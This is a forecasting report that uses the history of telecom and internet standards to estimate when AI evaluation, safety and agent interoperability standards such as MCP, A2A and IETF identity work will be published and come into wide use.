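The date when a standard gains legal force is the simpler one to estimate. The time from publication to the first deadline was 0.9 years for CALEA, 2.3 for emergency alerts, 3.4 for caller ID, about 6 for OSI and 10.4 for USB-C. If a legislature or regulator acts, the middle three values give a rough 25% chance of a first deadline within 2.3 years of publication, 50% within 3.4 and 75% within 6. For most standards, neither acts. If the law comes first, the two American cases suggest that the standard takes about three years after the law passes and the first deadline comes after four to five and a half.

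How long a standard takes to reach wide use depends on who gains from adopting it. The figures below are original estimates, in years from publication, for standards that do reach wide use.

| Situation | 25% | 50% | 75% | Chance of never | Main cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few large companies gain by adopting alone | 2 | 3 | 7 | 10% | Post-quantum encryption, TLS 1.3, HTTP/3 |
| The gain depends on others, no legal mandate | 8 | 15 | 30 | 40% | RCS, IPv6, DNSSEC |
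| The gain depends on others, legal mandate | 5 | 7 | 9 | 20% | USB-C, emergency alerts, caller ID, GOSIP |

The first row runs from the time TLS 1.3 took to the time projected for HTTP/3. In the second row, the 25% date is the time Apple took to support RCS, the 75% date is the time IPv6 took at Google, and the middle figure is a guess between them. The third row's midpoint is between USB-C's six years and caller ID's 8.4, and its one-in-five chance of failure is based on GOSIP. The 10% and 40% chances of failure are judgements, because three cases are too few to give a failure rate.

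Standards with a mandate took longer than TLS 1.3. That does not mean that laws slow adoption, because legislators mostly step in when companies have little reason to adopt a standard on their own. The fairer comparison is between the second and third rows, which suggests that a mandate may halve the wait. This is uncertain, because governments may also choose standards that were about to succeed, as USB-C was.

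Like the disputes between rival camps, these cases are few and well known, so the estimates probably overstate the typical delay. Dates nearer the 25% column are a better fit for an ordinary standard with no special obstacles. The chance of failure may be underestimated, because most standards that nobody adopted are too obscure to appear in a list like this.

The second row already includes RCS, which had a long holdout. A forecaster who uses that row should not add more delay for one company's refusal to join, and should change the chance of "never" only if that company controls something the others cannot work around.

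## How far telecom history applies to AI

Telecom and internet history gives these starting figures, in years, for standards that reach the stage in question.

| Stage | 25% | 50% | 75% | Chance of never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft to publication, working group draft | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 40% |
| The same, with two organised rival camps | 3.0 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 50% |
| Publication to first legal deadline, if a government acts | 2.3 | 3.4 | 6 | Most standards never get one |
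| Publication to wide use, a few large companies gain by adopting alone | 2 | 3 | 7 | 10% |
| Publication to wide use, the gain depends on others, no mandate | 8 | 15 | 30 | 40% |
| Publication to wide use, the gain depends on others, legal mandate | 5 | 7 | 9 | 20% |

Some differences between AI and telecoms shorten the timelines these figures imply, and others lengthen them. A difference that speeds up an agent protocol may delay a safety standard.

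### Standards that enforce themselves

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019), an early attempt to apply the history of standards to AI, distinguishes "network standards" from "enforced standards". Companies follow network standards without anyone checking, because incompatible products are worth little. Enforced standards deal with harm to outsiders. A factory saves money by ignoring a pollution limit whatever its competitors do, so someone has to monitor it and reward or punish it.

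In the adoption model used for IPv6, *n* is the extra gain a company gets from adopting a standard if everyone else adopts it too. *n* is large for an agent protocol but close to zero for a safety standard, so a company complies with a safety standard only if its own gain plus *f*, the fine it avoids or the reward it earns, exceeds the cost. If complying costs 5 and brings a gain of 1, the company won't comply until *f* exceeds 4, however many rivals do. *n* can even be negative, because a company that skips safety tests while its rivals spend months on them gets to market first.

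The reward for adopting a standard does not have to come from a law. ISO 14001, a standard for managing a firm's environmental impact, had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017, although Cihon puts the cost at $100,000 or more for some facilities. Firms paid partly to improve their reputation with regulators. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that two US think tanks, CSET and CNAS, held to draw lessons for AI from other industries. One case was LEED, a standard for green buildings, which property developers adopted before any law required it, partly because efficient buildings cost less to run. Another was the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Of the 98 countries it had listed, 72 had reformed enough to be removed.

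In all three cases, a customer, a regulator or a bank could see who had complied. Cihon argues that incentives get weaker the further an activity is from an ordinary sale, and that a safety standard for basic AI research is unlikely to develop without a concerted effort. If a developer trains a model and uses it only in-house, there is no buyer to ask for a certificate.

Firms may also comply in the cheapest way available. One international banking standard lets large banks choose the size of their safety buffer within a range, and a speaker at the workshop said they typically choose the riskiest end. AI developers would probably do the same if a safety standard offered them a range.

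### Measurements that nobody has settled

The rival modem makers of 1997 disagreed about how to reach 56 kilobits per second, but they could all measure that speed. A committee without agreed measurements has to settle what to measure before it can compare proposals. Agreed measurements are not enough to produce a standard, though, since the rival ultra-wideband groups could also measure data speeds and still reached a deadlock.

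According to Narayanan and colleagues, AI standards have been slow to emerge because people do not agree on a definition of AI, which makes it hard to agree on metrics, and because a standard written for one type of system may not suit another or stay useful for long. They add that researchers have little theory to predict what a change in training data or model size will do. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* that companies are deploying AI at scale while these questions are open, whereas older technologies had a long time to mature.

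The IETF model of when authors give up on drafts offers a rough way to estimate the delay. With a new version every three months, the time by which a share *q* of the drafts that can win consensus has reached agreement, in years, is

0.25 × ln(1 − *q*) / ln(1 − *b*)

where *b* is the chance of agreement with each version. Suppose disagreement about what a test measures halves *b* from 17% to 8.5%. Agreement then comes 0.4 years later at the 25% point, 1.0 years later at the 50% point and 2.0 years later at the 75% point. The halving is a guess, and the calculation assumes that the authors keep going.

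A committee can avoid this delay by defining terms or setting a format for reporting results, and leaving the disputed test or limit for later. In January 2019, ISO/IEC's AI committee was working on terminology, a general framework and three technical reports about trustworthiness, according to Cihon. Technical reports inform readers but set no requirements. A predicted publication date for "an evaluation standard" therefore means little unless the forecaster says what the standard will contain.

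### Systems that change within months

If a developer replaces its main model every six months, it will go through six or seven generations in the 3.3 years that a typical IETF standard takes. NIST took four years, from 2014 to 2018, to update its Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing security risks. Narayanan and colleagues consider that pace too slow for AI.

Rapid change in AI affects interoperability standards least. TLS works the same way whatever web page it carries, and an agent protocol can outlast the models that use it. Rapid change affects evaluation standards most, because a test result describes one version of a system.

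US rules for medical devices show how reduced testing for small changes can go wrong. A manufacturer can get quicker approval for a device that is very similar to an approved one, and can repeat this as the design evolves. Many small changes may add up to a device that nobody has fully tested, a problem known as "predicate creep". In an invented AI example, a standard lets developers skip retesting when an update raises a system's failure rate by no more than a tenth. After ten such updates, the failure rate could be 2.6 times as high (1.1¹⁰).

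Faveri and colleagues compare two European projects that faced changing technology. The INSPIRE Directive of 2007 set common formats for environmental data, but these were designed for static datasets and did not suit real-time sensors or machine learning. The Netherlands had to build costly software to connect its air-quality systems. NanoDefine, a project to settle what counts as a nanomaterial, built a tool that could take in new measurement methods and legal definitions, and it still worked after the European Commission revised its definition.

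An AI evaluation standard that names particular tests is likely to age as INSPIRE did. One that describes how to choose, validate and replace tests should last longer, but it leaves more room for testers to disagree about whether a developer has complied.

### A few firms and early releases

A few companies hold most of the knowledge about the strongest AI models. In 2019 Cihon found that, of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft took part in the US committee that feeds into ISO/IEC's AI work, and none took part in the British one. Those counts are old, but any committee without the main developers may publish on time and still produce a standard that they ignore, as advertisers ignored Do Not Track.

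Concentration can also speed up adoption, as it did for QUIC. A few AI developers could put a common agent protocol into most of the products people use. They could also spread an evaluation standard quickly if they wanted to.

They can also release a specification before any committee meets. Cihon's examples are TensorFlow and PyTorch, free software libraries that became shared tools for building AI through wide use. Agent protocols have followed a similar path, and in July 2026 the IETF was still holding exploratory sessions on them. Early release lets engineers find faults before the formal process starts, as happened with SPDX, a format for listing software components. It helps safety standards much less because, as Cihon notes, the groups behind such software have no experience monitoring whether people around the world follow a rule.

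Cihon also compared AI with 5G, where companies fought over patents and governments saw the standard as a matter of national power. He thought a single worldwide standard might be less commercially rewarding in AI, and that AI standards were less politicised in 2019. He expected them to become more politicised, and they have begun to.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC handed six of their most delayed AI drafts to a small group of experts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), which presents the decision as a balance between speed and consensus. *EU AI standard setters’ pause of consensus process has international fallout* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that ISO and IEC then refused to develop two of the standards in parallel, and that the United States and others were also opposed. The Europeans may have saved drafting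 time but lost agreement elsewhere.

### AI tools and the time to reach agreement

AI tools can write a draft in an afternoon, but most of the time before publication isn't spent writing. In Huitema's 2018 sample, publication took an average of 1,183 days, of which 403 went to the period before a working group adopted the draft and to final editing. If AI halved both, the average time to publication would fall from 3.2 years to 2.7. Larger savings would have to come from the working group, where people test designs and argue about them.

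AI can also help with standards work. W3C's *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (2026), a note by its Advisory Board, says that experts can use AI to build demonstrations and write tests quickly, so a group can check an idea during a meeting. The note also warns of subtle errors and of long AI-generated arguments that other members have to read.

The IETF is receiving more drafts but not approving documents any faster. It received 387 new drafts in the 15 weeks to 2 November 2024 (IETF 2024), 481 in the same weeks a year later (IETF 2025), and 733 in the next 19 weeks (IETF 2026). The weekly rate rose from 26 to 32 and then 39, while the steering group approved 4.1, 3.7 and 3.7 documents a week. The first two periods are the fairer comparison because the third covers a different season. The same reviewers now have more drafts to consider, but few drafts from 2025 would have reached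 approval yet, so these figures cannot show whether AI-assisted drafts will move through the process faster.

It is not clear how much of the rise is due to AI. In *Measuring AI authorship of IETF drafts*, Jiménez (2026) scored 1,473 drafts from January to April 2026 using text statistics and four AI models. He found limited machine-like style and no clear sign that it was growing. He acknowledges that his method is weak, because formal technical prose and the English of non-native speakers can both look machine-written. The scores were highest for groups that write about abstract frameworks and lowest for those that define exact data formats, so they may reflect a draft's subject more than whether AI wrote it.

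Reviewers are the scarce resource. Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare, a long-standing IETF participant, warned in the abstract of a talk for the July 2026 IETF meeting that easy participation strains "a finite pool of expert attention". *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026) gives both sides of the argument. Feng, who is not a native English speaker, decides what to say and then uses AI to put it into English. Farrell writes that when he cannot tell whether he is talking to a person, the only rational response is to treat the message as spam. Both want the IETF to write guidelines. This affects timing because chairs judge consensus largely from these discussions.

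Disputes about consensus also continue for reasons unrelated to AI. The IETF chair's report for July 2026 lists five appeals since the March meeting. One is an accusation that the chairs of the TLS group falsely claimed consensus on a draft about quantum-resistant signatures.

On this evidence, AI tools are not a reason to expect earlier publication dates. A fall in the time drafts spend in working groups would be a reason to change that view.

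### Whether standards can lead practice

A sceptic could reply that all these comparisons start counting too early. Standards usually spread what good firms already do, so the delay that matters is the wait for a practice worth copying. The workshop heard that standards from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace safety rules, "are not meant to be novel" and that the agency relies heavily on work industry bodies have already done. The failure of the OSI protocols also supports the sceptic's view.

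Faveri and colleagues draw almost the opposite lesson. They argue that incompatible systems take far more effort to reconcile once they are established, so they want common definitions and measurements early. Their best example is the International Telegraph Convention of 1865, in which delegates from twenty nations agreed on common rules while the network was still growing.

The International Telegraph Convention of 1865 came early compared with later telecom agreements, but Samuel Morse had opened his line between Washington and Baltimore 21 years before. The delegates agreed on how to connect networks that already worked. Telegraph history is therefore evidence that early agreement on interfaces is possible, but it offers little evidence about whether people can agree on safe practice before anyone knows what it is.

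Standards can sometimes be written ahead of practice. The IETF designed much of TLS 1.3 in committee, and it spread quickly because the companies that could install it had helped write it. IPv6 was also written ahead of practice, but without that advantage. Writing a standard early is a reasonable bet when its authors are also its main users and gain from adopting it. These conditions hold fairly well for agent protocols, only partly for evaluation standards, and hardly at all for safety standards.

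The workshop concluded that comprehensive AI standards may take several years. None of its five cases came from telecoms, so it is a useful check on the telecom figures. OSHA took more than seven years on average to develop and issue a standard between 1981 and 2010, and speakers said the full process can take 10 to 12 years. The telecom medians for publication and a first legal deadline add up to 6.7 years, which is close to the OSHA average, although OSHA writes binding rules itself and often has to defend them in court.

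### Adjusted figures for the three kinds of standard

The figures below are original judgements, in years, and the reasons follow.

| Kind of standard | First draft to publication (25% / 50% / 75%) | Never published | Publication to wide use (25% / 50% / 75%) | Never in wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent interoperability, based on software already in use | 1.0 / 2.3 / 4.2 | 40% | 2 / 3 / 7 | 25% |
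| Evaluation, setting a test method | 2.5 / 4.3 / 6.2 | 50% | 4 / 7.5 / 15 | 50% |
| Safety, setting limits on risk, no mandate | 3.5 / 5.3 / 8.2 | 60% | 8 / 15 / 30 | 60% |
| Safety, setting limits on risk, legal mandate | 3.5 / 5.3 / 8.2 | 60% | 5 / 7 / 9 | 20% |

**Agent interoperability.** When companies have already released and tested the specification, the 25% and 50% publication dates move a year earlier because much of the design work is done. The 75% date stays the same because early release doesn't settle disputes. A design that starts in committee keeps the original estimates of 2.0, 3.3 and 4.2 years. Two rival camps still add one year to the 25% and 50% dates and two years to the 75% date. The estimate for wide use starts from the first stable release of the specification, because companies will ship products before the committee finishes. The chance that no single protocol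 reaches half of the market rises from 10% to 25%, because a server can support several at once.

**Evaluation.** Unsettled measurements add 0.5, 1 and 2 years to publication, following the calculation above, and 10 percentage points to the chance of failure. The times to wide use in the row without a mandate are halved, because a few developers could bring an evaluation standard into wide use, whereas IPv6 and DNSSEC needed thousands of separate operators to act. The times are not cut further because a single holdout delayed RCS. The chance of never reaching wide use rises from 40% to 50%, because models may outgrow the tests first.

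The estimate for safety standards includes the same addition for measurements. Treating the argument over acceptable risk as a contest between two camps adds another one, one and two years and another 10 points. The resulting 75% date of 8.2 years may be slightly late, because a long argument over limits also gives researchers time to improve the measurements. Without a mandate, the chance of never reaching wide use rises from 40% to 60%, because one developer gains nothing from another's compliance.

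The original publication figures still apply to evaluation and safety standards that only define terms, set a reporting format or describe a procedure, though they may be optimistic. IEEE 7000, a procedure for dealing with ethical concerns during system design, took about five years, from 2016 to 2021. In 2019, Cihon expected the earliest standards in that series to need about one more year. Judging by CALEA and the emergency alerts, a law that depends on an unfinished safety standard does not shorten these times, but it makes a procedural standard more likely, because a committee with a deadline can drop the limits it cannot agree on.

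## Forecast for agent interoperability standards

Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to book a hotel in Vienna for less than €150 a night. The hotel chain has its own agent that takes bookings. The chain has never dealt with the company behind the traveller's agent.

To book a hotel, a traveller's AI assistant has to read her calendar, which means connecting to a tool that another company made. It has to find the hotel's agent and learn what that agent can do. The two agents then exchange messages about a task that may take seconds or days, with questions and changes along the way. The hotel also needs to know whose agent is asking and whether the traveller allowed it to spend her money. Each of these jobs (tool connection, discovery, messaging, and identity and permission) needs rules that both companies follow. Conversation between a person and her own assistant matters less here because,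 according to an IETF article on agent standards, it is often specific to that assistant.

### MCP and A2A

In November 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI assistants to tools. The maker of a calendar app, for example, writes one small server program that accepts requests in a fixed format, and any assistant that uses the format can call it. Connecting 10 assistants to 50 tools then takes 60 pieces of software instead of 500.

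MCP's version of 28 July 2026 departed from the previous version by removing the opening handshake. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains that the application and server used the handshake to agree on a version and a set of features. The server could then issue a session number, which the application had to repeat in every later request. A request failed if it reached a machine that did not recognise the number, which was awkward for services that spread their traffic over hundreds of machines. Each request now carries everything the server needs. The revision also moved features such as long-running tasks out of the core and into optional extensions with their own version numbers.

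Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 so that AI agents can message each other. A hotel, for example, publishes an "agent card", a file at a standard web address that lists what its agent can do and how to contact it. A customer's assistant reads the card, sends the hotel's agent a task and follows its progress. Version 1.0 came out on 12 March 2026, 11 months after the first release. That is about as fast as the quickest two or three RFCs in Huitema's 2018 sample, but A2A's maintainers did not have to satisfy reviewers from the whole IETF.

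Version 1.0 also broke older software. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* lists the changes, many of them small. For example, the status of a task in progress changed from "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING", so a program that looks for the old word does not find it. The address of the agent card had already changed in July 2025. A2A has official software kits in six programming languages, and the JavaScript kit reached version 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification. The kits can still handle version 0.3, so companies can upgrade at different times.

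MCP and A2A now both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. MCP moved there in December 2025, and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced on 27 August 2026 that A2A had joined. Companies agree on shared technical rules at the foundation, so it meets this report's definition of a standards body, and both protocols count as published. It is still unclear whether their current versions will last and how many companies will use them.

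### Finding another company's agent

An agent card helps only an assistant that already knows which hotel to ask. Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), launched in summer 2026, is meant to help agents find services. People from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face wrote it, with contributions from Cisco, Nvidia, Salesforce and others, according to *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026). The list of contributors includes neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, whose assistants would do much of the searching. Branscombe adds that whoever controls how agents find services can influence which services they find, which gives companies a reason to fight over discovery that they do not have over message formats.

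The IETF discussed agent discovery at a meeting on 21 July 2026, but participants did not agree on how far a search should reach (IETF, 2026). Eric Rescorla thought discovery across the whole internet was implausible and a different problem from discovery inside one company. Jonathan Rosenberg wanted to limit the work to a single organisation. Jari Arkko proposed a middle course, in which an agent asks a known and trusted partner. Neither Rosenberg's nor Arkko's proposal would cover the traveller's search for any suitable hotel in Vienna.

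Éric Vyncke, the steering group member responsible, said a group could be ready by November if discussion went well in September, but not even by March if people disagreed about everything. He was unsure whether the IETF would charter one at all. It is therefore too early to forecast a date for a discovery standard.

### Formal work at the IETF, W3C and NIST

The IETF uses a "birds of a feather" session, or BoF, to test whether a subject deserves a working group. Its work on agent messaging went through several meetings before it reached that point. Rosenberg and a colleague held an informal side meeting in Montreal in November 2025. In January 2026, Raggett (2026) told a W3C mailing list about a proposed IETF group that would probably use A2A as the baseline for an agent protocol. A meeting on 18 March 2026 only coordinated existing efforts and was not meant to form a group (Internet Society,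 *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*). The log in Krishnan (2026), *Agent Communication Protocols*, shows that a group-forming session was requested on 17 May 2026 and approved on 11 June.

By the time of that session, on 23 July, the organisers had dropped their plan to build an agent protocol on A2A. They instead wanted a "session" layer underneath MCP and A2A, which would keep track of a shared task across interruptions, devices and companies. Their example was a business trip in which the traveller says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight" while several agents work on different parts of the trip.

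IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), which are still a draft, record these non-binding polls:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 |
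| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 |

Three-quarters of those who took a side wanted a group with this charter, and about the same proportion thought the charter's scope was wrong. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the organisers, suggested that people had read "correct" as "complete". That may explain some of the votes, but speakers also disagreed about the charter's content. Several wanted to drop the part that describes how the pieces fit together, while Ted Hardie wanted to write it first.

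The last poll is a worse sign than the vote on scope, because more than three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as offered to build the result. Do Not Track also had people to write its text, but it ended because too few websites were willing to act on it. Santosh Pallagatti asked what would persuade the MCP and A2A communities, which already manage sessions at scale, to rebuild on a new IETF layer. Maxwell Gerber pointed out that MCP was about to remove its own sessions. However, an MCP maintainer proposed a change to the charter, which suggests that the MCP and IETF communities are at least talking.

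The proposed group had no charter when it met, as IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* shows, and so no milestones to miss.

The W3C's AI Agent Protocol Community Group held several meetings in autumn 2025, according to W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from November 2025 by subject* (2025). Anyone can join a community group, and its reports are not W3C standards. A working group would have to take up the subject before the W3C could issue a Recommendation.

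NIST rarely writes interoperability protocols. In February 2026 it announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on applying existing identity standards to agents. It has more influence over what US agencies buy and run, as its deadline for TLS 1.3 showed.

### AI Preferences as a test of the IETF's speed

The IETF has already tried to move quickly on one contested AI question. In January 2025 it chartered the AI Preferences working group to let publishers state, in a form that software can read, how AI companies may use their content. A newspaper could attach the statement to each page or put it in robots.txt, the file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. The group had a narrow job because the charter in IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* rules out enforcing the preferences, checking the identity of visiting programs and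 auditing AI training.

The working group planned to send finished documents to the steering group in August 2025. In Huitema's 2018 sample, review by the wider IETF and final editing took another 235 days on average, so the plan implied publication around April 2026, about 450 days after the group started. That would have been among the fastest in his sample.

In June 2025 the chairs reported that the group was almost done, and the July minutes (IETF, 2025) still gave August as the target. The last call came in September. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) describes how several participants then objected to the basic idea. They argued that AI is a technique rather than a purpose, so a publisher who refuses "AI" may also be refusing translation, tools for blind readers and ordinary search engines, all of which now use it. A preference about AI would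 be a little like a preference about whether others may process a page with Python.

The editors rewrote the vocabulary around purposes, with categories for training large general-purpose models, showing users AI-generated output, and showing search results that link to the source and quote it word for word. According to the IETF's log, the deadline for the document on attaching preferences was extended by a year on 23 September 2025, to August 2026, when the vocabulary was also due.

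The group did not agree on the new categories either. In March 2026 its co-chair, Mark Nottingham, reported that it had removed many of the contentious terms, and that it made progress at its special meetings but little between them (IETF minutes, March 2026). The vocabulary reached its sixth numbered revision on 27 April 2026, but the draft on attaching preferences expired because nobody had posted a new version after October 2025 (IETF document list). The vocabulary's seventh revision still carried a warning that its contents did not reflect consensus (IETF). Both documents were due in August 2026, and the group scheduled another meeting for the 26th of that month (IETF (2026)). *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the group was still working in October.

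If the group agreed on both texts today, 5 December 2026, another 235 days would bring publication to late July 2027. That is 2.5 years after the charter, which matches the 25% figure for a standard whose authors have not settled what they are measuring or defining. The slip of at least one year matches the year that the calculation added at the 50% point for this kind of disagreement. One case cannot confirm the method, but the urgency of the subject clearly did not speed up the IETF. Publishers and AI companies have more to fight over than the makers of two booking agents, so AI Preferences is a better guide to standards for permission than to standards for messages.

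### Convergence and fragmentation

MCP and A2A do different jobs, and the same organisation now oversees both. According to an announcement by A2A Protocol, more than 150 organisations support A2A, including Google Cloud, Amazon's cloud service, Microsoft Azure and the software firms Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. This is the project's own count and does not measure how many agents use A2A to exchange messages, but a rival would have trouble assembling a similar list. Flanagan, a digital identity consultant, looked at the IETF's and W3C's AI work in October 2026 and found less direct duplication than one might expect.

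Branscombe's list of other protocols, however, suggests fragmentation. It includes AGNTCY, which began at Cisco, the Agent Network Protocol, and a proposal to move agent traffic off the web's main protocol. Three unrelated projects share the initials ACP. David Mooter of the research firm Forrester described the situation to her as a "land grab". At the IETF, Suhas Nandakumar said that dozens of frameworks for building agents each had their own way of sending messages.

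The forecasts for tool connection and messaging do not add the one to two years for rival camps, because a long list of protocols is weaker evidence of a standards war than it looks. The 56K modem and Wi-Fi disputes each had two organised camps whose products could not work together. Most of the largest AI companies, by contrast, support MCP for tool connection and A2A for messaging, and the alternatives are small or do a different job. A company can also support several protocols in software at low cost.

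Breaking changes are a more immediate problem. If the hotel upgraded in March 2026 and the traveller's assistant depended on the JavaScript kit, the assistant had to rely on the compatibility mode until July. But breaking changes do much less harm early than late. 802.11n still succeeded after companies had sold products based on its drafts for years.

MCP and A2A could also start to compete. Many companies make an agent available as an ordinary MCP tool, so the assistant could call the hotel's agent the way it calls a calendar. Model Context Protocol's *Agents Charter* describes the resulting conventions for finding agents, delegating work and holding longer exchanges as ad hoc, and it set up a working group to consider what MCP should add. According to *I Mapped Every MCP Working Group, Interest Group, And Extension* (Lane, 2026), that working group became an interest group on 16 October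 2026. This makes MCP less likely to replace A2A soon, but companies can keep using MCP to call agents without any additions to the specification.

### Forecast for tool connection

MCP is already public, so this section forecasts when it will become stable. A version counts as lasting if its core goes two years without an incompatible change, so the earliest anyone could confirm that the July 2026 version is lasting is July 2028.

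The IETF figures for a new design are 2.0, 3.3 and 4.2 years from first draft to publication. Counted from November 2024, they give November 2026, March 2028 and February 2029. The comparison is reasonable because an RFC is also meant to stay fixed for some time, though the MCP text is much easier to change than an RFC.

A separate calculation starts from the revisions. Suppose that each incompatible revision has a one-in-three chance of lasting, and that a version that does not last is replaced after a year. The chance that a lasting version is out after *n* such revisions is

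1 − (2/3)ⁿ

A one-in-three chance each year gives 33% by July 2026, 56% by July 2027, 70% by July 2028 and 80% by July 2029. That rate is a guess. It is slightly higher than the IETF figures imply (under 25% by July 2026) because the new version has a smaller core and later changes can go into extensions.

The two methods' estimates differ by at most eight months. The forecast keeps July 2026 as the 25% date because the version exists. The other two dates, November 2027 and May 2029, are midpoints between the two estimates. The chance that no lasting version ever appears is 10%.

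Wide use means that about half of the products that connect AI models to outside tools support the July 2026 design or a successor to it. When a few large companies gain by adopting alone, the usual figures for a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of wide use are 2, 3 and 7 years. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all adopted earlier versions of MCP during 2025, so most of the work is upgrading software they already run. Post-quantum encryption spread in the same way and passed half within two years. Subtracting a year from the first two figures therefore gives a 25% chance of wide use by July 2027, 50% by July 2028 and 75% by July 2033.

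### Forecast for agent-to-agent messaging

A2A's time to wide use is measured from version 1.0, dated 12 March 2026. Adding the figures of 2, 3 and 7 years gives March 2028, March 2029 and March 2033. An agent protocol ordinarily has a 25% chance of never reaching wide use, but 40% is more realistic for A2A. This is because exposing an agent as an MCP tool is easy, and large platforms may keep most agents inside their own systems, where they do not need a shared protocol.

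The IETF's session layer needs a separate forecast, starting from 17 May 2026, when the organisers filed their request. The organisers want to design something new, so the early-release discount does not apply. The IETF figures of 2.0, 3.3 and 4.2 years give May 2028, September 2029 and July 2030. These dates may be slightly early, because the two Token Binding documents, which also needed a new working group, took 3.4 and 4.0 years.

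This work is less likely to succeed than a draft that already has a working group. This forecast assumes a 75% chance that the IETF charters a group, given the strong vote in favour and the equally strong vote against the scope. Working group drafts succeed 60% of the time, so the chance that a standard is eventually published is 45%, and the chance that it never is is 55%. If the work does succeed, the chance of publication by September 2029 is 50%, which makes the overall chance of a published standard by then about 23%.

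A2A does not depend on the IETF's success. If the session layer fails, the hotel's agent and the traveller's assistant can still exchange messages, but changing a complicated trip halfway through will depend on what each company has built.

### Forecast for identity and authorisation

The hotel can complete the booking only if it trusts the assistant. OAuth, an existing IETF standard, covers part of this problem by letting a person give an app limited access to an account without handing over a password. Another IETF group, WIMSE, is working on how programs prove their identity when they run across several companies' systems. The agent session group planned to leave identity and permission to the OAuth and WIMSE groups.

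People at the IETF disagree about whether this division of labour will work. Suresh Krishnan, a proponent of the session layer, expected the OAuth group to handle what an agent is allowed to do. Kathleen Moriarty had already written in the chat that OAuth had been found not to fit, and pointed to newer proposals. Stephen Farrell worried that the permission data passed between agents would be very complicated, and that no proof of concept showed anyone could handle it safely.

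The difficulty is partly about definitions. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that participants at the IETF's November 2026 meeting did not always distinguish the identity of a piece of software from that of one running copy. Suppose the hotel's agent creates a helper agent to take the payment. The card company might need to know which product the helper is, which copy is running, who created it, or only that the traveller approved a charge of up to €150. Identifying the software does little to establish whether it has permission, and permission can be proved without revealing who gave it.

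Identifying agents also creates a privacy risk. A list of websites someone visited reveals less about her than an instruction to find a cheap flight that suits her medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. If every agent carries an identifier that many companies can recognise, those companies could combine such requests into a profile. But hiding too much makes it harder to work out who is liable if the assistant books a room at €400. In July, Naveed Ihsanullah raised the related problem that sessions end and credentials expire, so a record of an agent's actions is of little use unless someone can still identify the person or company responsible.

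The work is spread across several groups. The IETF's November meeting included a birds-of-a-feather session called AUDIT on tracing what agents do, with 30 of its 90 minutes set aside for discussing scope and charter (IETF agenda).

The IETF puts "ietf" after the word "draft" in the name of a document that a working group has adopted. IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols* lists draft-klrc-aiagent-auth and draft-liu-agent-operation-authorization, which have their authors' names there instead, so no working group had adopted them. Only 14% of drafts that start outside a working group become RFCs. Dick Hardt, who helped write the original OAuth 2.0 standard, has made a third proposal. If the three were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.86³, or 36%. They are not independent, since demand for a solution helps all three, and a group could also write a new draft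 from the best parts of each. An estimate of 50% allows for this, and is the same chance used for a standard whose definitions are unsettled.

The forecast uses the same method as the one for AI Preferences. Counting 2.5, 4.3 and 6.2 years from 17 May 2026 gives November 2028, September 2030 and July 2032.

How quickly a standard comes into wide use depends on which part of the job it does. A few AI developers could have their assistants sign every request, and a company such as Cloudflare could check the signatures for all its customers. Web Bot Auth, another IETF group, is working on this simpler problem of letting automated visitors prove their identity to websites. Honouring a stranger's permission to spend money is harder, because each hotel, bank and shop has to decide what it will accept. The estimate of 3, 5 and 11 years from publication lies between the figures for a standard that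 a few companies can switch on (2, 3 and 7) and those for an evaluation standard (4, 7.5 and 15). The closest precedent is caller ID authentication, which also depends on every company involved and took 8.4 years with a law requiring it.

Counted from the 50% publication date, these figures give September 2033, 2035 and 2041. If 40% of such standards never reach wide use after publication, the overall chance of wide use is 0.50 × 0.60, or 30%. An industry specification could meet the need first, as A2A did for messaging.

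| Original estimates | 25% | 50% | 75% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool connection: lasting version of MCP | July 2026 | November 2027 | May 2029 | 10% |
| Tool connection: wide use | July 2027 | July 2028 | July 2033 | 10% |
| Messaging: wide use of A2A | March 2028 | March 2029 | March 2033 | 40% |
| Messaging: IETF standard for sessions | May 2028 | September 2029 | July 2030 | 55% |
| Identity and authorisation: IETF standard | November 2028 | September 2030 | July 2032 | 50% |
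| Identity and authorisation: wide use of that standard | September 2033 | September 2035 | September 2041 | 70% |

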